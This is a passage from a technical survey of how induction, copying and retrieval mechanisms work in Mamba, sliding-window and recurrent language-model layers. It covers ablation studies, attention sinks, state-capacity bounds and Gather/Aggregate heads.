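Blocking the flow of information between two particular tokens was harder. In attention, a researcher can do this by setting one weight to zero. Sharma and colleagues found no clean equivalent in Mamba because the convolution has already mixed neighbouring tokens. Instead, they replaced a token's input to the recurrent path with an average, ten layers at a time, which hides the token from every later one. Hiding the subject made the correct answer much less likely when they did it in the earliest layers or around layers 43 to 48.

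Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, zeroed individual entries of $M$ in nine layers at a time, using 672 facts that every model in the comparison knew. Blocking the path from the subject to the final token in fairly late layers clearly damaged performance in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2. Other results differed by architecture. GPT-2 depended on the words that state the relation ("is owned by") in very early layers, while the Mamba models depended on them only in later ones. Llama 3 and Mistral followed the transformer pattern.

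Zeroing $M_{ij}$ cuts a link between positions, not strictly between tokens. It blocks what the state stored at position *j*, but the convolution has already copied some of token *j* into the next few positions, whose entries are not zeroed. In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) likewise argue that earlier methods fail to capture precise interactions between tokens, and propose their own decomposition.

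The two studies also seem to disagree on relation words, which Sharma and colleagues found important in Mamba's early to middle layers. Sharma and colleagues hid those words from all later tokens, while Endy and colleagues hid them only from the last token, so both results may be right. The relation could spread among nearby tokens early on and reach the last token later.

Endy and colleagues also split the channels by how fast they decay. Blocking only the slowest-decaying third had nearly the same effect as blocking all of them, and blocking the fastest third did almost nothing. The channels that carry facts over a distance may therefore be a minority, which is a reason to be cautious about averaging a Mamba-1 layer into one map or one head.

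### Where the tests go wrong

A head in a recurrent layer that copies reliably in a short prompt may fail in a long document. The factual prompts in these studies are single short sentences. With a decay of 0.99 per token, a stored value keeps 89% of its strength after 12 tokens and less than 0.01% after 1,000. The state can also hold a dozen tokens without much interference. Claims about retrieval therefore need tests at the context lengths they cover.

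The choice between zero and mean ablation matters at least as much here as in transformers. Wang and colleagues prefer the mean because zeroing can produce abnormal activations. *Mamba Knockout* may contain an example. When Endy and colleagues zeroed the final token's link to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the correct answer rose to almost 1, however low it had been, and they don't explain why. Until someone repeats the test with mean ablation, it would be rash to conclude that the link normally suppresses correct answers.

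The choice of what to zero also matters, because zeroing a head's output leaves its recurrent state intact, whereas damage to its inputs enters that state and stays there. Cai and colleagues erased the convolution history in Qwen3.5-9B, let the model process four more tokens, and then restored either the history or the recurrent state. Four tokens later, the model's predictions were about ten times further from normal with the history restored than with the state restored (0.070 against 0.007 in KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). New tokens had already overwritten the erased history by then, but the effects of the erasure persisted in the state.

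Some methods rank heads by entropy, assuming that a head with concentrated attention is doing something specific. Entropy requires positive weights that sum to one, so each row of $M$ first has to be converted to absolute values and rescaled. The resulting score largely reflects how quickly the head's memory decays. A head that forgets everything within three tokens has low entropy and seems focused, while one that retains the whole prompt seems diffuse. Given what Endy and colleagues found about slow channels, such a ranking could put the important heads last. Wang and colleagues instead rank heads by how much the answer changes when each head's output is replaced, which works the same way for every layer type.

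Most of the knockout results come from removing blocks of nine or ten layers, so they locate a stretch of the network but not a head. In the smallest models that Endy and colleagues tested, nine layers are 37.5% of the network, and the damage was correspondingly severe. Changing one component at a time can miss its effect if another layer takes over, in which case the researcher has to remove both. If two layers depend on each other, removing either one is enough to show the effect. Bick and colleagues found such a dependence between two heads in a pruned Llama model, where disabling either head reduced multiple-choice accuracy to guessing and disabling both did no further harm. Hybrids need single and joint ablations across both kinds of layer, because either kind could take over from the other.

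## Can a sliding-window layer hold an induction head?

A sliding-window (local) layer can hold an induction head, but the head works only when the earlier occurrence of the current token lies within the window. Copying from further back requires either a full-attention (global) layer or a chain of layers that pass the information along. There is little direct evidence on how trained models divide copying among these layers.

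### How far a window reaches

A previous-token head only has to attend one token back, so any sliding window of two or more tokens, counting the current one, is enough.

An induction head has to reach further. If A stands at position *p*, B at *p* + 1, and A recurs at *p* + *d*, the head at the second A must attend *d* − 1 positions back. The window extends *w* − 1 positions back, so the head can reach B only if

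$$d \le w$$

When a pair occurs several times, only the latest occurrence has to fall within the window. So a local head can keep attending to a name that recurs every few hundred tokens.

Consecutive local layers can still relay information from outside the window. Each layer can move it at most *w* − 1 positions forward, so *n* layers can move it at most *n*(*w* − 1). Gemma 3 has five local layers before each global one and a window of 1,024, so its local layers can move information at most 5,115 positions between global layers.

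Attention only moves information forward. A token halfway between the two occurrences of A has to pass on "B came after A" before A recurs, and the second A can't affect what that token passes on. If the model selects what to pass on, it has to predict what will be useful later. This is feasible for a document's topic or its main character's name, but not for an arbitrary pair of tokens.

A relay could pass on every pair, which would remove the need to guess which ones will be useful. For example, a head could always attend exactly 1,000 positions back and copy that position's contents into a spare subspace. Each position would then hold its own pair and one older pair, and a local induction head could match on either. This nearly doubles the range, but longer distances require more storage and more layers. To cover 100,000 tokens with a window of 1,024, each position would have to hold about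 98 pairs, and the model would need almost as many local layers in succession. Attending to one exact position so far back is also harder to learn than attending to the previous token, and a model with global layers gains little from it.

Parameter count can also limit summaries. *InfoFlow* (2026), a theoretical analysis of multi-layer transformers, estimates that when a head gathers an entire sequence at one position, the number of parameters the next feed-forward block needs grows exponentially with the ratio of sequence length to embedding dimension. The estimate applies to tasks that depend on all tokens at once, so it probably overstates the number of parameters needed to relay a few pairs.

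### A repeat 1,500 tokens back

Suppose a story introduces "Odile Marchetti" and mentions neither name again until "Odile" appears 1,500 tokens later. If each name is one token, "Marchetti" is then 1,499 positions back.

In Gemma 2, with a window of 4,096, an induction head in any layer can attend to "Marchetti", provided that an earlier layer has recorded that "Odile" came just before it. In Gemma 3, a global head can still do this directly, but a local head can attend at most 1,023 positions back, which leaves "Marchetti" 476 positions out of reach. Local heads can only relay the information through intermediate positions. For a single intermediate position to attend to "Marchetti" and be visible from the final "Odile", it must be one of the 548 positions between 476 and 1,023 tokens back.

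| Distance of the repeat | Gemma 2 local layer (4,096) | Gemma 3 local layer (1,024) | gpt-oss local layer (128) | Global layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | Within reach | Within reach | Within reach | Within reach |
| 1,500 tokens | Within reach | Out of reach | Out of reach | Within reach |
| 5,000 tokens | Out of reach | Out of reach | Out of reach | Within reach |

The order of layers also limits how early a long-range induction circuit can form. Gemma 3's first five layers are local, and its sixth is global. The earliest circuit that can copy directly over more than 1,024 tokens would therefore pair a previous-token head in one of the first five layers with an induction head in the sixth. Gemma 2 also starts with a local layer, but its second layer is global.

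### Separate position encodings

Some windowed models also encode position differently in local and global layers. Most current models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on the distance between their tokens. In a head of dimension *D*, pair *m* rotates by $b^{-2m/D}$ radians per token, where *b* is a constant called the base.

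Gemma 2 uses a RoPE base of 10,000 in all layers. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, Gemma 3 keeps this value in its local layers and raises it to one million in its global layers. The fastest pair of dimensions turns by one radian per token under either base, so both kinds of layer can distinguish the previous token from its neighbours. The slower pairs turn much less with the larger base. Over 1,500 tokens, a pair three-quarters of the way from fastest to slowest turns by about 86 degrees with the smaller base and less than 3 degrees with the larger one. An 86-degree turn removes 93% of what that pair contributes to a match between identical contents. The larger base therefore leaves more of the query and key usable for matching a token regardless of how far back it is, which a long-range induction head needs.

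Google chose the larger base to extend the context, not to control where heads form. It trained the models on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then rescaled the position encoding of all but the smallest model to handle 128,000 tokens. The rescaled models' perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) stayed low up to that length and rose quickly beyond it.

Meta's Muse Glimmer divides local and global layers more sharply. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes three local layers, each with a 2,048-token window, for every global layer, with RoPE applied only in the local layers. The global layers get their position information from what the local layers write to the residual stream. A previous-token head would be easiest to build in a local layer, while a global layer could match content at any distance without interference from RoPE's rotation. The model would be a good place to look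 for an induction circuit split between layer types.

### Why short prompts mislead

On a prompt shorter than the window, the mask excludes no earlier token, so a local layer computes ordinary full attention. A test on such a prompt can't show how far back the layer's heads can attend. The usual prefix-matching test is only 100 tokens long, so it fits even in gpt-oss's 128-token window. A local head there could score perfectly on it and still be unable to copy anything from 200 tokens back.

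Windowed and full attention are equivalent on prompts shorter than the window, so a large difference in their scores indicates a software error. In the Gemma 2 forum thread *Can't repro MMLU*, dzhulgakov reported that a base model scored 58% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The prompts were shorter than the window, but disabling it raised the score to 71%, which showed that the windowing code had a bug. A later version of the library fixed it.

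Ablation on short prompts can overstate the importance of a local head and understate that of a global one. If removing a local head stops the model from copying, the head matters at that distance but may contribute nothing at a longer one. If removing a global induction head does no harm, a local head may be doing the copying instead, which it couldn't do at a longer distance.

A better test puts unrelated text between the two occurrences and varies the distance from well below *w* to well above it. For Gemma 2, the longer distances require prompts of more than 4,096 tokens, which fit within its context limit of 8,192. The mask forces a local head's score to zero past the window, whatever the model has learned, so the useful measurements are whether the model still predicts B and which heads it needs to do so.

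### The heads of Gemma-2-2B

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) surveyed all 208 heads of Gemma-2-2B. They predicted each head's output from its average attention between types of token over a large corpus, then ranked the heads by how far their actual outputs differed from the predictions. Separately, they gave each head an induction score, its average attention to the correct token in a prefix-matching test.

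Four induction heads are among the fifteen with the largest departures. One of them, L15H0 (head 0 in layer 15), has the highest induction score of all 208 heads, 0.94. The other three score about a third.

The survey doesn't sort heads by local and global layers. Nor does the model's standard configuration settle the matter: Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists 26 layers, 8 heads per layer and a window of 4,096, but leaves the field for layer types empty by default. The order has to come from code. Google's *Source code for maxtext.models.gemma2* runs each pair of layers with the local one first, and EasyDeL, an independent software library, follows the same order. Adler and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 25, so even-numbered layers are local and odd-numbered ones global:

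| Head | Induction score | Layer type |
|---|---|---|
| L15H0 | 0.94 | Global |
| L17H3 | 0.37 | Global |
| L22H4 | 0.35 | Local |
| L4H4 | 0.33 | Local |

The check matters because other sources could lead to the opposite answer. The early code that dzhulgakov quoted made the odd-numbered layers local, also counting from zero. Another forum thread, *Sliding window vs. Global Attention*, quotes a warning from vLLM, a program for running models. The warning also refers to "every odd layer", which fits Google's order only if the first layer is number one. At the time, vLLM disabled Gemma 2's window and capped inputs at 4,096 tokens. An experiment on that setup would have run every layer as global, with no visible effect on the results.

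L22H4 and L4H4 are the most direct evidence that local layers can hold induction heads. A third of a head's attention on one particular earlier token is far more than chance. But both heads have a window of 4,096 tokens, half of Gemma 2's context, so they are weak evidence on whether similar heads develop with windows of 1,024 or 128. Adler and colleagues also didn't ablate the four heads to test their role in copying, or trace which earlier heads supply the information they match on.

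The strongest head may also be in a global layer only by chance, since half the layers are global. But the survey's duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token, follow the same pattern. Among those that Adler and colleagues list for Gemma, the three with the highest scores (0.75, 0.53 and 0.38) are in global layers, and the two with the lowest (0.33 and 0.19) are in local ones. This hints that matching heads favour global layers, but the lists cover only heads at the two ends of the ranking by departure from the average, so a full sort of all 208 heads could easily overturn it.

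In a related experiment on GPT-2, Adler and colleagues repeated chunks of 128 tokens. At such distances, every layer of Gemma 2 can attend to the whole prompt, so the scores of local and global heads are directly comparable. But these scores don't measure how the heads behave at distances beyond 4,096 tokens.

### What average perplexity can hide

Google tested its choice of windows by training models with different settings and comparing their perplexity on held-out text. In Gemma 3's tests, increasing the number of local layers per global layer from one to as many as seven made little difference. Shortening the window also did little harm in 2-billion-parameter models with one or three local layers per global layer. According to the report *Gemma 2*, when Google shortened the window of the finished 9-billion-parameter model, perplexity stayed at 1.63 going from 4,096 tokens to 2,048 and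 rose to 1.64 at 1,024.

These results don't show that long-range copying survived, because perplexity averages over all tokens and few of them depend on it. Suppose a share *f* of tokens can only be predicted by copying from outside the window, and losing that ability raises the loss on each of them by *δ* nats. The average loss then rises by

$$\Delta L = f\,\delta$$

If one token in a thousand is of this kind and its probability drops from 0.9 to 0.006, *δ* is 5 nats and the average loss rises by 0.005. A perplexity of 15 would become 15.08, a difference too small to see on most charts. Yet the model would have lost the ability completely, and it would fail if a user asked it to repeat a reference number from page one.

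Taken at face value, even the rise from 1.63 to 1.64 is large enough to include such a loss. It corresponds to about 0.006 nats per token, which could come from one token in 800 getting worse by 5 nats or equally from many tokens getting slightly worse.

However, every model in these comparisons kept some global layers, which may have done all the long-range copying from the start. We would expect flat perplexity in that case too. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher could group tokens by their distance from the nearest earlier passage that reveals them, and report the loss for each group. If local heads had been copying over distances that a shorter window excludes, shortening the window would raise the loss only in the groups beyond the new limit.

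### Retrieval heads and streaming heads

More is known about which heads need a long view in models that have full attention everywhere. *DuoAttention* (2024) divides heads into retrieval heads, which need all earlier tokens, and streaming heads, which manage with the first few tokens and the most recent ones. To find out which is which, the method computes each head's output both ways and blends the results with a trainable number *α* between 0 and 1:

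$$\text{output} = \alpha \cdot \text{full attention} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{streaming attention}$$

Every *α* starts at 1. Training then adjusts the values to reproduce the original model's behaviour on long synthetic texts that contain a passkey for the model to retrieve. Heads with an *α* above a chosen threshold keep their full cache, and the rest keep only a small, fixed-size cache.

A local layer resembles a layer made up entirely of streaming heads. In full-attention models, however, *ZigzagAttention* (2025) reports that dividing heads by *α* tends to leave retrieval and streaming heads in the same layer. Making a whole layer local forces all its heads into the streaming role, including any that would have become retrieval heads.

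*Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) found that strong retrieval heads in two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models were almost exclusively in the later half of the layers, and that the same heads scored highly on different documents. Gemma and Muse Glimmer, however, spread their global layers evenly from bottom to top. Either their early global layers mostly do something other than retrieval, or retrieval heads form in earlier layers when a model has fewer global layers.

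The label "streaming" also doesn't rule out copying. An induction head that only matches nearby repeats would lose nothing under streaming attention and would get a low *α*. Streaming heads may also have learned different things from heads in local layers, because they could attend to the whole context during training rather than just a local window.

No published study appears to have directly compared induction or retrieval heads in the local and global layers of Gemma 3, gpt-oss or any other windowed model. The head-level work on gpt-oss is mostly about attention sinks instead.

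### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a position, usually the first in the text, that receives far more attention than its content justifies. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head still has to put its attention somewhere when no position is relevant. This is the normal situation for an induction head, because most tokens do not continue an earlier pattern. Adler and colleagues found that on ordinary text, L15H0's output stayed close to its average prediction, while 202 of the 208 heads departed further from theirs.

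According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), what a head reads from its sinks is nearly the same for every token, so the sink works like a constant added to the head's output. When researchers gave heads a learnable extra key, the sink moved from the first token to that key, so the first token is not essential. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink in GPT-2-style models to three interacting components. Architectures that lack any one of them also form sinks, so different models may form them through different circuits.

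Some heads use their attention sink. Adler and colleagues found three early heads in GPT-2 whose attention to the start-of-text marker tracks the current position almost perfectly, and which write a position signal based on that attention. They found no such group of heads in Gemma-2-2B.

In a local layer, the first token drops out of view after *w* tokens. DuoAttention solves this for its streaming heads by keeping the first few tokens in the cache permanently. OpenAI's gpt-oss instead gives each head a learned number *z*, which competes with the real tokens in the softmax:

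$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{z} + \sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of token *j* and $a_j$ is its attention weight. As *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, the model discards the share that goes to *z* and doesn't rescale the rest, so the weights on real tokens can add up to less than one. Because *z* is a parameter, not a position in the text, it stays available wherever the window is.

If all 128 tokens in a window score 0 and *z* is 7, the real tokens together get about 10% of the attention. If one token then matches with a score of 10, it gets about 95%. This allows a local induction head in gpt-oss to add almost nothing to the residual stream until it finds a match.

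The first token still keeps some of its role in gpt-oss. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that the 20-billion-parameter version has sinks at the start of the text, especially in the middle layers, and that their strength rises and falls from layer to layer. The paper suggests that this happens because local heads have less access to the first token, while the following global layer can attend to it again. That explanation can only hold for prompts longer than the 128-token local window. The paper also suggests that the first-token sink persists because the learned number has no value vector, so a head can't use it to add a constant to its output, as it can with the first token.

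Local layers also influence sinks in the global layers above them. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) identified a direction in gpt-oss's residual stream that predicts later sinks, then altered the stream along that direction at layer 10, a local layer. Average sink strength in global layers 11, 13 and 15 differed by 0.056 between a high and a low setting, and the effect had the same sign on all 30 prompts. In a smaller pilot, the effect was close to zero at layer 8 (local) and small at layer 9 (global), so layer type alone doesn't explain the result. Layer 10's position immediately before a global layer may matter more.

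Google's reports on Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 describe no learned sink. Once the first token has left the window, an idle local head in these models must attend to some token within the window. If that token's value is less neutral than the first token's, an induction head in a local layer would not only miss long-range matches but also add noise when it does. Ablating the head could then improve long-range predictions, even though it helps with short-range ones.

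## Can a recurrent layer copy on its own?

Recurrent layers can copy without attention. Their fixed-size state limits how much they can copy, but current models fail far below that limit. A small Mamba-2 model can learn to repeat strings of about 4,000 tokens if training starts from suitable weights, yet a pretrained Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters can't repeat a 300-token string of shuffled words.

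### The limit on copying

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove a bound for any model with a fixed-size state. Suppose the model reads a random string of *L* tokens from a vocabulary of *D* and then has to repeat it. When the string ends, all the model knows about it is in the state. A state of *b* bits can take at most $2^b$ values, so the model can produce at most $2^b$ different answers, but there are $D^L$ possible strings. Therefore

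$$P(\text{exact copy}) \le \frac{2^b}{D^L}$$

Once the string carries more bits than the state can hold, each further token divides this maximum by *D*. Adding parameters or computation per token doesn't raise it, because the argument depends only on the state's capacity.

A transformer avoids the limit because its cache grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the last *n* tokens and outputs the token that followed it. It works like an induction head that matches on several tokens at once, and it can fail only if the same run of *n* tokens occurs twice in the string. In a random string of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $D$, the probability of such a repeat is below $L^2/D^n$. With 26 letters and *n* = 8, the transformer would fail on fewer than five in a million random strings of 1,000 letters. The network's width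 grows in proportion to *n*, but the length it can copy grows exponentially with *n*, which is why Jelassi and colleagues describe that length as exponential in the number of heads.

Trained transformers appear to use a similar method. Jelassi and colleagues tested a transformer trained to copy on strings that contained duplicate runs of tokens. It handled runs of up to four tokens but got worse from five onwards, as a lookup on five tokens would.

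### Where copying fails in practice

Jelassi and colleagues also compared pretrained Mamba models with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same data. Each prompt contained a passage twice, then its first word, and the model had to complete the third copy. The smallest Pythia, with 410 million parameters, clearly beat the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion, although the Mamba models generally predicted ordinary text slightly better. Shuffling the words, which makes a passage harder to compress, lowered Mamba's accuracy more than Pythia's. The largest Mamba's accuracy fell to zero at 300 tokens.

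The bound can't explain this failure. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token carries at most 15.6 bits, so 300 tokens carry at most about 4,700 bits, which fit in fewer than 150 32-bit numbers. Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge that the large Mamba models have a large enough state.

For a model whose dimensions are known, the gap can be calculated. Trockman and colleagues trained a two-layer Mamba-2 with 1,024 channels and a state of 128 numbers per channel. At 16 bits per number, the state holds

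$$2 \times 1{,}024 \times 128 \times 16 \approx 4.2 \text{ million bits}$$

This is enough for about 269,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, or more from a smaller one. (Mamba-2 layers usually double the number of channels internally, which would double the figure.) With the usual starting weights, the model struggled to learn to copy even 1,000 tokens, less than 0.4% of the bound.

### How much is due to training?

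Trockman and colleagues suspected that the usual starting weights were part of the problem, because layers trained from them attended only to the recent past. Their alternative, mimetic initialisation, makes a recurrent layer resemble attention before training begins. It sets the decay close to 1, so the state retains old tokens, and correlates the query and key projections, so similar tokens match. In Mamba-2, it also sets the short convolution to pass each token through unchanged at the start of training.

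With better starting weights, the same two-layer model could fit strings of about 4,000 tokens, about four times as long as before but still only 1.5% of the bound. In another test, a state size of 32 with the new starting weights did about as well as 512 with the usual ones. The models still failed on strings much longer than those they had trained on, so the change did not produce a general copying procedure.

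Ordinary pretraining has some of the same benefits. Trockman and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained 130-million-parameter Mamba to copy strings of 50 characters, and it then copied longer strings about as well as a model trained from scratch with mimetic initialisation. They also placed individual layers from a 48-layer pretrained model into new models. A few layers, notably layer 31, made copying much easier to learn. These layers already had slow decay and correlated queries and keys.

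It is therefore hard to attribute the failure of the pretrained 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba to its starting weights alone. Jelassi and colleagues tested the model only by prompting, so fine-tuning might improve it. Still, a model can have layers suitable for copying without having learned to use them whenever a prompt requires copying.

### Interference between stored values

The bound assumes that a model can use every bit of its state to store information. But a recurrent layer adds all its stored values into one matrix, so they start to interfere with each other long before the state reaches that limit.

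Suppose a layer stores $v_1$ under the key $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and then $v_2$ under $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, with full write strength and no decay. The keys overlap, with a dot product of 0.6. Plain linear attention adds the two entries:

$$S = v_1k_1^\top + v_2k_2^\top$$

A query equal to $k_1$ then returns $v_1 + 0.6v_2$, which mixes the wanted value with the other one. Under the delta rule of Gated DeltaNet, the layer first removes what the state already returns for $k_2$, which here is $0.6v_1$:

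$$S = v_1k_1^\top + (v_2 - 0.6v_1)k_2^\top$$

| Query | Plain linear attention | Delta rule, pairs seen once | Delta rule, pairs seen twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | $v_1 + 0.6v_2$ | $0.64v_1 + 0.6v_2$ | $0.87v_1 + 0.22v_2$ |
| $k_2$ | $0.6v_1 + v_2$ | $v_2$ | $v_2$ |

The delta rule returns the newest value exactly, but its correction weakens the older value, $v_1$. After one pass, a query for $k_1$ therefore gives a less clear answer than under plain linear attention. When the text repeats both pairs, the delta rule removes more of the error each time, whereas plain linear attention keeps the two values in the same proportions.

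An overlap of 0.6 is unusually large. Two random keys with 128 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.09, but small overlaps add up. In plain linear attention with 1,000 stored pairs, the combined interference is nearly three times as large as the correct value. But the interference points in a random direction, so the correct token often still scores highest. A layer can therefore store more pairs than its keys have dimensions, though errors become more likely as the number of pairs grows.

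### When the model knows what to look for

A small state should matter less if the question comes before the text, because the model then has to retain only the answer. Jelassi and colleagues found this in small models trained to find a short run of tokens in a text and output what followed. The recurrent models handled texts longer than those in training perfectly when the run came before the text, but did badly when it came after.

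Pretrained models do not manage this as well. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) tested two Mamba-2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on phone-book lookup, giving the name to look up before the list. Accuracy still fell as the list grew. Inserting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the accuracy of one model, NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2, on long lists.

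The cause appears to be Mamba-2's step size, which controls both how much the layer writes to its state and how fast that state decays. To retain a phone number, the model needs large steps at the number's digits and small steps at later entries. Yarden and colleagues recorded the step sizes at the ten digits in the version with the marker and transplanted them into the version without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level with the marker. The reverse transplant removed the marker's benefit. Enlarging the steps at the right digits was enough to give nearly perfect accuracy.

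The step sizes are wrong because the target entry becomes distinguishable too late in the network. With the marker, a linear probe could distinguish the target from other entries after one or two layers. Without the marker, that signal took nearly ten layers to reach full strength, and the step sizes took several more to reflect it. By then, the text had passed through many of the layers that would have needed to store the number.

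This may explain why the small models did better. Training on a single lookup task could lead their early layers to compare each token with the question, while training on general text doesn't favor making that comparison first.

### Associative recall and the short convolution

The associative recall task isolates the matching step. The model reads pairs such as A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1, then the query C, and has to answer 3. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models of seven architectures on this task, with 32 pairs per prompt.

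To find out how each model solved the task, they changed the key in the prompt so that the model no longer gave the correct answer. They then restored the original activation at one position in the second layer's input. If restoring it at the value's position (the 3) recovers the answer, the first layer must have stored the preceding key there, as in induction. If restoring it at the final query recovers the answer, the first layer has already retrieved the answer.

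| Architecture | Best probability of the right answer | Position that restores it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | Value |
| Based | 98.9% | Value |
| Mamba | 90.3% | Query, in four of five sizes |
| DeltaNet | 85.3% | Query |
| Hyena | 29.9% | Query |
| BaseConv | 8.5% | None clearly |
| H3 | 1.8% | None clearly |

Based alternates short convolutions with linear attention, so it learns induction without softmax attention, using a convolution in place of the previous-token head. DeltaNet corrects interference, but this did not give it an advantage over Mamba here, even though the task's random pairs test storage fairly directly.

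Mamba also relies on its convolution. It failed to learn the task when Arora and colleagues removed the convolution or reduced it to a single token, but learned it when the convolution covered two tokens. A convolution isn't sufficient, however, since Hyena has one too.

Tests inside the Mamba layer showed that its "direct" retrieval also has two steps. In nine of the ten trained models that had learned the task to any useful degree, the convolution carried the key's identity to the following key. In A 2 C 3, for example, the convolution at C covers the three tokens before it, so it can combine A and 2 at that position. The recurrent state then stores the association and retrieves it when the query arrives. Arora and colleagues count this as induction because one component forms the association and another retrieves it, even though both are in the same layer.

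Trockman and colleagues found that Mamba-2 copies better when its convolution is initialized to leave tokens unchanged. This is consistent with the point above, because training can later alter the convolution, and copying a whole string in order can also rely on position signals from earlier layers.

In a second task, Associative Treecall, a random grammar determines which keys and values belong together, and the two need not be adjacent. Mamba was the best architecture overall. It learned the task even without its convolution, and the largest model of this kind gave the right answer a 93.4% probability. Without the convolution, Mamba formed the association at the value in one layer and retrieved it in the next, much as a transformer does. A recurrent layer can therefore replace a previous-token head, but Mamba learned to use one this way only when the task had suitable structure and the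 convolution couldn't do it instead.

### Gather and Aggregate heads

Bick and colleagues found a similar division of labour in much larger, pretrained models. One of their tests asks the model to memorise a dictionary:

> present:50
> institute:0
> scallops:84
> neuropsychiatry:67

The prompt then asks for the value of "scallops". A Gather head collects the contents of each line into a summary at the line break that ends it. In a later layer, an Aggregate head at the end of the prompt attends mostly to the summary of "scallops:84", which supplies the answer. In a multiple-choice question, the lines are the answer options, and the Aggregate head retrieves the letter of the correct one.

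To locate the heads, Bick and colleagues removed layers from the end of Llama-3.1-8B until its score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU collapsed. They kept the smallest version from before the collapse and removed all but one head in each of its last two layers. This pruned model scored 66.3% on MMLU. Its score fell to 24.4% without the Gather head and 25.6% without the Aggregate head, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's average on tests of general knowledge stayed at 39%, so the lost ability was specific to retrieval.

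One head mattered so much because the pruning had removed the other heads that might have taken over. In the complete model, with 20 dictionary entries, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the Gather head and to 62% without the Aggregate head. On MMLU, disabling ten such heads in the complete model lowered the score only from 68.1% to 61.9%, but disabling twenty lowered it to 38.1%.

Question format also affects how much the heads matter. Disabling twenty of them lowered Llama's score on the science test ARC-Challenge from 84.3% to 49.3% when the questions were presented as a conversation. In the standard version, which compares the probabilities of complete answers, the score fell only from 54.9% to 47.3%.

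### The same heads in recurrent models

Bick and colleagues applied the pruning method to two recurrent models, Llamba-8B (Mamba-2) and Falcon-Mamba-7B (Mamba-1), and found a pair of critical layers in each. They then masked the attention matrices of the remaining heads in all three models so that Gather heads could move information only within a line or answer option, and Aggregate heads could read only the final tokens that held the summaries. The models kept their MMLU accuracy, which is good evidence that the two-step procedure is enough to select the answer.

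The recurrent models needed more Aggregate heads and recovered less of their score:

| Pruned model | Layer type | Critical layers | Aggregate heads | Share of MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full attention | 16 and 17 of 32 | 1 | 98% |
| Llamba-8B | Mamba-2 | 16 and 17 of 32 | 2 | 95% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | Mamba-1 | 35 and 36 of 64 | 4 | 86% |

Bick and colleagues conclude that a recurrent head is weaker at aggregation because its attention spreads to the neighbours of the target token. They add that in the hybrid Zamba2 the attention layers perform the aggregation, and that restoring Llama's layer 17 improves Llamba.

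However, a "head" in Falcon-Mamba is a single channel, which outputs one number per token, while a Llama head outputs 128. Recovering 86% of the score with four channels could equally mean that selecting one of four letters takes very little capacity.

Llamba's heads are also weak evidence that recurrent models develop this mechanism independently. Llamba was trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B, a process called distillation, and its critical layers are the same as Llama's. Falcon-Mamba is a better test because its developers trained it without a transformer to imitate.

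Llamba-8B's MMLU score also fell only from 60.7% to 58.1% when Bick and colleagues disabled 30 of its retrieval heads, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 68.1% to 38.7%. They interpret Llamba's smaller drop as redundancy among many weak heads. But before any heads were disabled, Llamba scored only 20% on SWDE, a test of extracting facts from web pages, compared with Llama's 91%, so it had little retrieval ability to lose, at least on that test.

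### One mechanism or two?

The two studies seem to disagree. Arora and colleagues found that transformers store associations at the value, while Mamba and DeltaNet retrieve the answer in a single layer. Bick and colleagues found the same two-layer procedure in both transformers and Mamba models. They attribute the difference to the setting, because they examined large pretrained models on ordinary benchmarks, whereas Arora and colleagues trained models of up to three layers on artificial tasks.

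Arora and colleagues instead cite their Treecall result, which shows that Mamba can learn a two-layer mechanism when it can't rely on its convolution. They suggest that this may explain the heads in pretrained Mamba models. But these models normally keep their convolutions, and on Treecall the models that kept them still retrieved mostly within one layer. The length of the segments may matter more. A four-token convolution can join a key to an adjacent value, but it can't summarise a whole answer option, so the model may need a separate layer for that.

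The two mechanisms are also similar in where they put the information. Arora and colleagues' small Mamba models combine the key and value at the token after the pair. In the dictionary prompt, a Gather head puts its summary at the same position, which is the line break. Both models then retrieve the association from there, and the main difference is whether this takes one layer or two.

Repeating Arora and colleagues' transplants in Falcon-Mamba could settle the question. If restoring the activation at the line break, in the layer before the Aggregate heads, brings back the answer, the model has stored the association at the line break. If restoring works only at the end of the prompt, an earlier layer has already retrieved the association. Comparing short and long dictionary entries would also show whether the convolution handles the association when a pair fits within its span.

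### Removing individual channels

A different test doesn't assume that the mechanism has heads. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) repeated one token throughout a prompt of otherwise random tokens and ended the prompt with that token. They then measured the probability each model gave to the tokens that had followed the repeated token earlier in the prompt. All three recurrent models they tested favoured these tokens, as an induction head would.

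They then used the gradient of the correct token's log-probability to estimate how strongly each channel in the recurrent blocks affected it, and set the top-ranked channels to zero. The table shows how much of the copying signal each model lost, compared with zeroing the same number of random channels.

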